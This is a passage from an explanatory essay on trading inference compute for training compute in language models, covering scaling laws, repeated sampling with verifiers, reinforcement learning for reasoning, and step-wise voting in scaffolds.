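Ruiloba Portilla gives the gap as 1.4 OOMs, but 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, which is 1.16 OOMs. He also writes the two levels of training compute as "10e24" and "10e25", which strictly mean 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, though he probably means 10^24 and 10^25. Either way, they differ by one OOM, so the exchange rate is about 1.2, close to Jones's figure for Hex.

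The match is probably luck. Each group covers half an OOM of training compute, so the models in the two groups could be 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs apart, and the rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3. Most developers of closed models don't disclose training compute, which adds to the error. Inference is also counted in tokens, and the weaker models probably use fewer FLOP per token. If they use a third as many, the rate in FLOP would be about 0.7.

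A more serious problem is that the benchmark runs that use 1.6 million tokens mostly come from different models than the runs that use fewer, whereas Jones could hold a network fixed and vary only its search. Developers may have trained the models that use more tokens specifically to reason, so some of the apparent effect of extra inference may come from better training methods.

In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores rose with token use and then levelled off or fell, so extra inference could replace only a limited amount of training compute. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. The number of tokens a model could usefully spend generally grew over time. But his analysis covers single runs and leaves out repeated attempts with a checker, the method that let inference replace the most training compute in the Epoch study.

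He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, a tenfold increase in tokens raised its score by about five times as many points as it did for the smaller model. On tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. In general the larger model's advantage was greatest on the harder benchmarks. (There were only two levels of reasoning effort per model, so each slope rests on two points.)

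Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that inference replaces training least effectively on harder, longer tasks, although he concludes the opposite at one point. If the larger model gains more from each additional token, giving both models more tokens widens the gap between them, and the smaller model can catch up only if it gets far more tokens than the larger one. This agrees with what Snell and colleagues found on difficult mathematics.

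### Training small models for longer

Companies with many customers usually make the reverse trade and spend more on training so that the model costs less to run. The starting point is the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, named after a DeepMind model. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. For a given amount of training compute, the loss is lowest with about 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more data. This takes more training compute, but the model then uses less compute for each token it generates.

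*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes et al., 2024) adds inference compute to this law to find the model that reaches a given loss with the least total compute over training and use. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects two trillion tokens of use minimizes total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer, which saves 17%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and ten trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%.

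Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling across this range, although more slowly than a scaling law fitted at ordinary ratios would predict. An earlier analysis had proposed a critical size, about 30% of the Chinchilla optimum, below which no amount of data would let a model reach the same loss. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence of such a limit, though they tried the most extreme ratio only on their smallest model.

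Developers have moved a long way toward training smaller models on more data. Llama 2's smallest model trained on nearly 300 tokens per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the size of new models relative to the Chinchilla optimum is halving about every 15 months. Villalobos and Atkinson predicted this shift and pointed out that it leaves room for heavy inference, because a model designed to run cheaply for millions of people is likely to be well short of the point where extra inference stops helping.

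### One law for training and inference

If a developer knows in advance that a model will make hundreds of attempts at each problem, a different model may be worth training. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the Chinchilla law to cover this case by adding a term for the number of attempts, k:

L(N, D, k) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + G ÷ k^γ

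The loss here comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP, so the training budget limits N and D. Making k attempts takes 2Nk FLOP per token, so the inference budget limits N and k. With the same inference compute, a model one tenth the size can therefore make ten times as many attempts.

Roberts and colleagues fitted a scaling law to 106 small models, then compared models with equal training compute and equal inference compute. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best conventionally trained model had 455 million parameters. The inference compute allowed it about two attempts, and it succeeded 27% of the time. A 37-million-parameter model trained on far more data could make about 27 attempts and succeeded 50% of the time. The small, long-trained models did better on all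 eight tasks, and still did better after fine-tuning on the three tasks where it was tested.

None of their models had more than a billion parameters, and on several tasks even the winners solved less than 10% of the questions. The measure also gives full credit for one correct attempt among many wrong ones. But the result suggests that last year's best general model isn't the strongest candidate for heavy inference. A developer could spend the same training compute on a small model built to make huge numbers of attempts, which would improve the rate without changing how the model runs.

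Another recent law gives some support to the idea that the two kinds of compute work best together. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits pass@k to training compute separately for each value of k, the number of attempts. The negative logarithm of the success rate falls towards a floor as a power of training compute, and the exponent is larger for higher k. So with more attempts, each tenfold increase in training compute removes a larger share of what lies above the floor. If that holds for frontier models, heavy inference makes further training more valuable. That would favour the view that the first transformative system will need nearly as much of both as developers can supply.

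### Why the rate differs between tasks

The rate is easiest to see for a single problem with a perfect checker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The number of attempts needed for a 90% chance is then

k = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 2.3 ÷ p when p is small

The table shows how many extra attempts it would take to match a tenfold increase in training that raises p. The probabilities are made up for illustration.

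| p, weaker model | p, stronger model | Attempts, weaker | Attempts, stronger | OOMs of attempts per OOM of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 10% | 229 | 22 | 1.0 |
| One in a million | 1% | 2.3 million | 229 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 1% | Never succeeds | 229 | None |

The amount of extra inference needed to replace training depends on how much the training improves the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Training can't multiply that chance by much on an easy problem, because it was already good. On a hard problem, training may raise it from one in a million to one in a hundred, and the weaker model then needs ten thousand times as many attempts to match the stronger one. If the weaker model has no chance of solving the problem, no number of attempts is enough.

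A benchmark score averages over all these cases. For any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. Progress on a whole benchmark is much slower, and researchers have found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls only as a power of k. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) repeats the explanation from earlier work that most benchmarks contain a long tail of very hard questions, which models solve only after an enormous number of attempts. The exchange rate of 1.2 on GPQA Diamond could therefore reflect a mixture of questions with a rate near zero and questions with no finite rate. A system can fail some questions and still pass an exam with a pass mark of 70%, but in a job, one step that it can't do may stop the rest.

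Current scaling laws can't settle whether a finite amount of extra inference can make up for less training on the hardest problems. In one formula from Roberts and colleagues, the term G ÷ k^γ falls towards zero as the number of attempts, k, increases, so extra attempts can never reduce the loss by more than G. Under this formula, a model whose training leaves it further behind than that can't catch up, however many attempts it makes. They also fitted a formula which assumes that the chances of success on different questions follow a smooth distribution, with hardly any at exactly zero. Under that formula, the average success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase, so a finite number of attempts can make up for any shortfall in training. On models outside the original fit, the average error was 2.8% for the formula with a limit and 8.4% for the one without. That slightly favours a limit,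 but neither test went anywhere near a million attempts.

On some problems, extra inference may replace no training compute at all. Brown told Latent Space that a model without web access can't work out when somebody was born by thinking for longer if it didn't learn the date in training. He also doubted that reasoning would have helped GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, very much, and compared it to a pigeon trying to think hard about chess. Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding that models below a certain size never learn the rare and complex tasks in their training data, because the common tasks take up all their capacity. Training very small models and running them many times may therefore fail on difficult jobs, which may need those rare skills.

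The other large difference between tasks is whether answers can be checked. Hex has a definite winner, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Without such a check, a developer can take the model's most common answer across many attempts, which raised Minerva's score on MATH from 33.6% to 50.3%. According to Brown's slides, the gains from this method flatten out before 100 attempts. That is less than two orders of magnitude of extra inference, compared with the six that Villalobos and Atkinson projected for code with tests that are easy to run.

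None of these studies measured how much training compute extra inference can replace in open-ended work, such as running a negotiation or deciding which research project to fund. The benchmarks in the 2026 analysis lean towards science and checkable answers because those have enough public results. Brown argues that reasoning models can do well on tasks whose results are hard to check, citing Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes reports from web sources. People find it useful, but that doesn't show how much training the extra inference replaced, or whether a weaker model could have written an equally good report by working ten times as long. Such reports are also hard to score, so even in a careful experiment it would be difficult to hold performance constant while varying training and inference compute.

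## What longer reasoning and repeated attempts add

A developer can use extra inference compute to have the model reason for longer or attempt the job from scratch many times. Longer reasoning helps when each step depends on the last. Repeated attempts help if the model occasionally succeeds and there is a way to identify the successful attempts.

### Work in which each step depends on the last

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps the cups, two at a time. A language model reads the list of swaps and has to name the cup with the ball. If it answers immediately, it has to work out the position in a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred. Each layer does a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in sequence. If it instead writes down the ball's position after each swap,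 it only has to handle one swap per pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. They treated the transformer, the type of network behind language models, as an idealised machine that reads an input of length n and then writes t(n) intermediate tokens before it answers. They proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME*(t(n)² + n²)

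CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens, where n is the length of the input. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The asterisk means that the formula ignores logarithmic factors. Each written token therefore lets a transformer do at least one step of ordinary computation, and t(n) tokens let it do at most about t(n)² + n² steps.

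| Tokens written before answering | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only a small class of problems, which almost certainly excludes the five cups |
| About log n | Little more |
| About n | The five cups, and anything else that needs only a fixed amount of memory while reading the input once |
| About n² | Whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

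A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if its chain of thought has no length limit, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), which collects such results.

These theorems are about what some setting of the parameters could compute, and training may never find that setting. Several assume a slightly modified transformer, and the limits on short chains depend on unproven but widely believed conjectures. The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, so we can't use them to predict how many swaps it takes for a particular model to lose track of the ball. Some of the chains would be impractically long, since n² is 100 million tokens for an input of 10,000 tokens.

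Even so, they identify a kind of work where neither more training nor more attempts can readily replace a long chain of reasoning. A bigger model may have more layers, but these add only tens or hundreds of sequential steps, while a chain adds another full pass through the model for every token. Ten thousand copies that each answer immediately have no more layers in sequence than one copy does, so they can only guess the result of a long enough list of swaps.

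A model can also reason longer through "latent thought", in which the network passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such looped transformers can do every deterministic computation that a written chain can, in the same number of iterations. The looping uses extra inference compute that isn't included in a count of output tokens.

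### How models learn to use a long chain

A longer chain of reasoning lets a model do more work but also gives it more chances to make mistakes. Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps and the model gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance of a perfect run is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If the model learns to notice and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, each step is in effect 99.9% reliable, and the chance of success rises to 37%. Without this error correction, the developer would need about 23,000 attempts to have a 63% chance of at least one good run.

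Models learn such habits mainly through reinforcement learning (RL). The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, and the model writes several chains of reasoning for each one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make chains that ended in a correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If chains that double-check a result or abandon a dead end are right more often, the model will produce more of them, even if nobody supplies examples of good reasoning.

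The chains also tend to get longer. In the discussion of his essay *How well does RL scale*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies how AI improves with compute, gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its average chain grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training, although the developers hadn't tried to influence the length.

### Better tokens or more of them

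A reasoning model could score higher because it uses each token better or because it uses more tokens. The difference matters because the developer pays for better training once, while users pay for extra tokens on every query. Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate the two effects for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic. He assumed that Anthropic had made it by adding reinforcement learning to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

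Ord plotted the reasoning model's benchmark scores against the number of tokens it used, on a logarithmic scale, and found they lay close to a straight line. He then followed the line back to the number of tokens the older model used. The gap there between the line and the older model's score is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer chains of reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
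|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer chains used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than ten times as many on GPQA Diamond. Ord admits that the line can't stay straight all the way to 0% or 100%, so assuming that it does exaggerates the result for Mock AIME. When he allowed for a curve, he found that the larger share still came from longer chains.

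Anson Ho and Arden Berg had used the same data in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* and concluded that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. They attributed all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains with "extended thinking" turned off to training. But even in that mode, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and Ord attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to length. The two analyses also use different units, since Ho and Berg divided up a multiplier on training compute and Ord divided up percentage points.

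Ho and Berg estimated that the whole change was worth roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, the compute used to train a model to predict text, although their estimates ranged from onefold to a hundredfold. Extended thinking multiplied the tokens by another 10 to 20, so the total increase was between 20-fold and 60-fold. If the extra tokens produced the entire gain, 1.3 to 1.8 orders of magnitude of inference compute would have replaced one order of magnitude of training compute, which is within the range that other methods gave.

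There is no single correct way to divide the 28 points on MATH between the training and the extra tokens, because without RL the older model probably couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. The small amount of compute the training took matters more for whether a weaker model could be the first transformative AI. Ho and Berg thought that the reasoning models they studied had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from. The training compute T hardly changed while the inference compute I rose as much as thirtyfold. This is close to the inference-heavy case, except that the developer first had to train the old model a little further.

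### What further reinforcement learning buys

In his preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord concludes that a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute typically gives the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

The main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. Over roughly a hundredfold increase in inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points per order of magnitude. Over a similar increase in reinforcement learning (RL) compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points per order of magnitude. Matching the gain from one order of magnitude more inference compute therefore takes nearly two orders of magnitude more RL compute. Ord found broadly the same pattern in the training curve of o3, o1's successor, and in comparisons between o1,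 o3 and GPT-5.

This poor rate didn't matter at first because RL used so little compute that developers could increase it by a factor of 10 or 100 before total training compute doubled. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about 50. Ord therefore expects most further gains from this approach to come from longer reasoning, which would make heavy inference the main way to turn more compute into better results.

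Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference is often more efficient on tasks where it works, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and each slope is based on only a few points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one published experiment, an improved RL recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, a common RL algorithm. The experiment was far smaller than o1's training, but if the same were true of frontier models, RL would be about as good as inference.

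There is also some evidence that newer models get more out of each token. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. This almost ninefold reduction in eight months is much larger than the gain Ord's decomposition found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Part of it may come from a larger or better pre-trained model, so we can't attribute all of it to RL.

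Ord suggested that RL scales badly because the model gets very little information from each attempt, often just whether the final answer was right. A reader pointed out that a constant disadvantage would shift the scaling curve sideways without making it flatter. Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite fit, and suggested that part of the answer was that chains of thought get longer during training. If their average length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. The reader expected 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude of RL compute to match one of pre-training, rather than the 3 implied by Ord's figures.

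Another reader's objection counts more heavily against the idea that a weaker model could become transformative through inference alone. Ord compared the slopes for RL and inference compute in the range where both still help, but RL may also raise the level at which extra inference stops helping. The reader asked whether xAI's Grok 4 without its RL training could match the finished model if it had 100 times the inference compute, and clearly expected that it couldn't. Ord agreed that RL makes longer chains of reasoning productive, but said his point was that users must then pay for them. Epoch AI also says that RL has made some tasks possible that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference. If so, running last year's model for longer won't replace the cheap extra training.

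### Longer jobs need more tokens anyway

Models also use more tokens because people give them bigger jobs. A week's work takes a person about 40 times as long as an hour's work, but that doesn't make the person less efficient. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes measuring inference cost as a fraction of the cost of having a human do the same task. By that measure, a model has become more dependent on heavy inference only if the fraction rises. In a separate post, Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as people on the longest tasks the models complete half the time, and that this share hasn't increased.

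This weakens the broader claim that recent progress depends on ever heavier inference, but it doesn't affect the decomposition for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because both models answered the same questions. It also matters for the ordinary-budget test, since the routine budget should be much larger for a week's work than for an hour's.

In Redwood's account, the cost of running a model at first rises in proportion to the length of the task, as the cost of a person's work would, but it rises much faster near the limit of the model's ability. The post suggests that, for work that is easy to check, a model might plausibly need eight times the compute for a task twice as long. Compute would then grow with the cube of the length, so a month's work (20 working days) would take 8,000 times as much compute as a day's work, or 400 times as much per day. These numbers are guesses, and the post's charts use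 invented data, but the example shows how a model could keep improving with more inference and still become useless in practice.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does little

Reasoning models clearly beat their predecessors on most benchmarks. Ho and Berg compared pairs of models across all the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them. Scores rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others.

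The exceptions included GeoBench, in which the model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. OpenAI also reportedly found that its first reasoning model was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. Thinking for longer may not help a model that fails to recognise what is in a photograph, and RL on fiction is difficult because a program can't easily mark a short story. But Ho and Berg weren't confident about either explanation. On AidanBench, which tests open-ended answers, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a model known for good writing and probably trained with more compute.

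The 10% figure probably understates how common such tasks are in ordinary jobs, since benchmark designers prefer questions with definite answers. Even on benchmarks where reasoning helps, it doesn't help indefinitely. In the data Ruiloba Portilla collected up to 2026, scores levelled off or fell at high token counts in every period.

A straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore usually the middle of an S-shaped curve. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that repeated attempts by ordinary models produce curves of the same shape. So OpenAI's charts for o1 couldn't by themselves show that a long chain of reasoning was better than brute force, although the essay's guess is that it was.

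### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, coverage is about 63%, because some batches of 1,000 contain two or three successes and others contain none. Coverage is about 1% with ten attempts and 99.995% with 10,000, so on a single problem, a roughly thousandfold increase in attempts takes the model from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

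A benchmark score improves more slowly because the model's chance of success per attempt varies across problems. For example, an invented benchmark could have five equal groups of problems, with chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and zero.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 73% |
| 100,000 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% |

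In the middle of the table, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 20 points because it lets the model solve another group of problems. After 100,000 attempts, the model has solved every problem it can, so more attempts don't raise the score.

Problems in a real benchmark don't fall into such neat groups. Suppose instead that the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^b for small x. The share still unsolved after k attempts then falls roughly as k^(−b). If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the number of unsolved problems, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase.

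p is almost never exactly zero, because a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some tiny probability. But a model that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a one in 10^5000 chance of producing a particular answer of 1,000 tokens, which is effectively zero no matter how much computing hardware is available.

### Ten thousand samples from weak models

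Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on a large scale in *Large Language Monkeys*. For most tasks, they drew 10,000 answers per problem and counted the correct ones. They then calculated the chance that k answers picked at random from that set would include at least one correct answer. This gives a more reliable estimate of coverage than drawing k answers once.

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
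|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (real software issues) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (programming contests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The first result attracted the most attention, because the best system at the time solved 43% of the SWE-bench issues with one attempt at each. Using the same scaffold, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. All these models are weak by 2026 standards, but the results are still relevant because repeated attempts with a cheaper model solved more issues than single attempts with a more expensive one.

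The Pythia results illustrate the two extremes. The 160-million-parameter model scored a surprisingly high 57% on MATH, but some of its successes must be lucky guesses with bad reasoning behind them, because many answers in MATH are small whole numbers. A working program is much harder to produce by luck, and none of the Pythia models wrote one that solved a contest problem. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too little code in training.

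Coverage curves for models of the same family had similar shapes and slopes but different starting points when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. Within a family, the weaker model therefore needed roughly a constant multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach the same coverage. For many tasks and models, the negative logarithm of coverage also fell as a power of the number of attempts, which is the usual pattern for a whole benchmark. The fit was poor in some cases, notably on formal proofs.

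Whether a smaller model makes better use of the same compute depends on the task. With equal inference FLOP, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on school mathematics and formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always better on programming contests.

### Picking out the right answer

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On MATH, coverage for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%, so these methods missed the right answer more than half the time even though it was nearly always among the attempts.

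As attempts increase, the accuracy of majority voting levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. If the model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, a small sample may favour either answer, but a large sample will almost certainly favour the wrong one. Voting is even less useful for something like a business plan, since no two attempts would be the same.

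Instead of voting, a developer can have a model keep trying until an answer passes a test, though some tests accept wrong answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) explain that this method seems so promising because, if a checker rejects bad answers, the model can apparently keep going until it gets a good one. But unit tests, which run a program on selected cases, let some wrong programs through, and so do language models acting as judges.

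Suppose a model is right once in 1,000 attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, the verifier accepts all 100 correct answers and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct. A million attempts would produce ten times as many of each, and the share would still be about 9%.

In general, if the verifier accepts all correct answers and a fraction f of wrong ones,

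accuracy of accepted answers = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but they don't make that answer more trustworthy.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Accuracy if 1% of wrong answers pass | Accuracy if 0.01% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

A weak model needs a much better verifier than a strong one does. If the chance that an attempt is correct falls by a factor of ten, the verifier has to accept wrong answers about a tenth as often to keep the same accuracy. Running the same test again won't help, because a program that exploits a gap in the test will pass every time. The developer needs a second test with different gaps.

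Imperfect checks do more harm on problems the model can't solve at all, because every answer that passes is wrong. If 1% of wrong answers pass, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of producing a false success, and 1,000 attempts are almost certain to produce one. A system that makes 1,000 attempts will therefore almost certainly return a wrong answer that has passed its checks, when a single attempt would often have failed visibly.

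### Work that is hard to check

Repeated attempts work best in formal mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, so f is practically zero, and a model that succeeds once in a million attempts is useful if it can make enough of them. A person still has to check, mainly, that the formal statement matches what they meant.

Software is a less favourable case. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite depends on using the benchmark's own tests to recognise a good fix. Developers wrote many of those tests after they knew how to fix the bug. For a newly reported bug, someone would first have to write a test that detects it, which can be a large part of the job.

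In the drug-trial example, suppose an expert needs ten minutes to judge each of the weaker model's runs. Checking 1,000 runs would then take 167 hours, about four times as long as the working week the expert would have needed to do the analysis. Automatic tests could reject most bad runs first, but they can miss mistakes that leave the calculations consistent, such as an unsuitable comparison group.

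Open-ended research has the same problem on a larger scale. A laboratory can't try 1,000 proposed battery designs as cheaply as a computer can run 1,000 programs, and a new theory may take years to test. A manager usually gets only one attempt, because a company can't reorganise itself in 1,000 ways and keep the version that worked. Simulations and expert judges could help choose a plan in advance, but both would be imperfect verifiers.

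Repeated attempts need an external verifier at the end, whereas a long chain of reasoning produces one answer and lets the model do some checking along the way. But errors the model can't recognise will remain however often it checks. If its RL training in what to check was mainly on problems with clear answers, that skill may not carry over to management.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

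The two uses of inference are more closely related if reinforcement learning (RL) only teaches a model to produce more often what it could already produce occasionally. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued that this is the case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They found that models solved more problems after RL than before it when given a few attempts at each problem, but with enough attempts the original models solved more.

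A made-up example shows how that could happen. Before RL, a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B, because training has made it stick to a method that suits A. With one attempt per problem, average coverage is 45% for the trained model and 5.5% for the original. The original has higher coverage from 18 attempts on, and with 1,000 it solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model still solves only A.

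Commenters on *Tsinghua paper: does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a LessWrong forum discussion, raised several doubts about the paper. One noted that on a mathematics benchmark it wasn't trained on, the RL model was still ahead at 256 attempts, especially with certain RL algorithms, so any crossover must come much later. Commenters also argued that commercial developers train on far more varied problems than the study did, and that o3 was so much better than o1 that RL seemed to be doing more than making rare successes common.

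Another check in that discussion used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. With one attempt, the figure was 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 39 minutes for o1, a ratio of 7.8. With eight attempts, it was 24 and 151 minutes, a ratio of 6.3. If o1 had only become more consistent at things GPT-4 could already do, eight attempts should have narrowed the gap more. But the commenter called this a quick and dirty check. Eight attempts are very few, and OpenAI didn't train o1 from GPT-4, so part of the difference may not come from RL.

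Both sides could be right about different tasks. A short competition problem may have a solution that the original model finds once in 1,000 attempts, in which case RL mostly reduces the number of attempts needed. On a job that takes thousands of steps that depend on one another, the original model's chance of success may be so small that no feasible number of attempts would produce a success. An RL model that has learned to repair its mistakes can then do something that is new in practice, even if the original model could have produced the same text by extreme luck.

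If Yue and colleagues are right about some task, a developer with a perfect checker could skip the RL and rely on a very large number of attempts. With an imperfect checker, the RL would still be valuable. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, raising the model's success rate from 0.1% to 20% raises the accuracy of the accepted answers from 9% to 96%, even though it adds nothing to what the model can eventually produce.

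## What is gained by organising many model calls into one system

Independent attempts each start the same job from the beginning. A scaffold, the program around a model, can instead give each call a different part of the job and pass the results along. This can help enormously if the model can do every part but makes too many mistakes to finish the whole job. It helps much less if the model can't do one of the parts.

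### What each part of a scaffold adds

For the drug-trial analysis, one call might split the job into steps such as cleaning the records, choosing a comparison group and fitting a statistical model. Separate calls would then do each step. Tests and additional calls would check their work, and a final call would merge the results into a report.

Splitting a job into parts helps because the developer can keep the parts that went well and repeat only the others. Suppose a job has five equal parts, the model gets each one right 10% of the time, and each can be reliably checked. A complete run then succeeds once in 100,000 attempts on average. If the system works part by part, it needs about ten attempts at each, which take as much compute as ten complete runs. This reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10,000, but only if the developer can check the individual parts and not just the finished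 report.

Separate calls also let the model read only the text that matters for its part of the job. They can run in parallel, which saves time but not compute. Saving notes in files helps when a job produces more text than fits in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. Without notes, the model loses its early results, and starting again many times doesn't bring them back.

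Checking during the job lets the system use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones. Independent attempts are all equally likely to succeed, but an attempt that starts from a list of the previous one's faults may have a better chance. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles, calls this a "refinement loop" and the defining theme of 2025.

Merging runs can combine a good comparison group from one with a good statistical model from another, but it can also spread mistakes. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists two ways this happens in groups of agents (models that act in several steps, usually with tools). The agents may agree too early and so hide an error, or an error may spread when agents reuse each other's intermediate results.

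### A vote at every step

If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance of a perfect run is 37% for 1,000 steps but about one in 10^434 for a million. Repeating the whole million-step job until one run is perfect is therefore hopeless.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, proposed voting on each step instead. The program keeps asking for the next step until one answer is v votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case,

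chance that the vote is right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^v)

The chance of a perfect run is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. Each step takes about v ÷ (2p − 1) calls.

| Success per call | Lead required (v) | Calls per step | Perfect run, 1,000 steps | Perfect run, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 (no vote) | 1 | 37% | Practically zero |
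| 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 3 | 4 | 25% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | Over 99.99% | 98% |
| 60% | 40 | 200 | 99.99% | 91% |

If the formula's assumptions hold, tripling the compute makes the million-step job almost certain to succeed. Even a model that is right only 60% of the time can finish the job with 200 calls per step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long jobs need little more compute per step than long ones.

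The formula assumes that the right answer is the most common one at every step. At any step where it isn't, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win, as they do in majority voting on whole answers.

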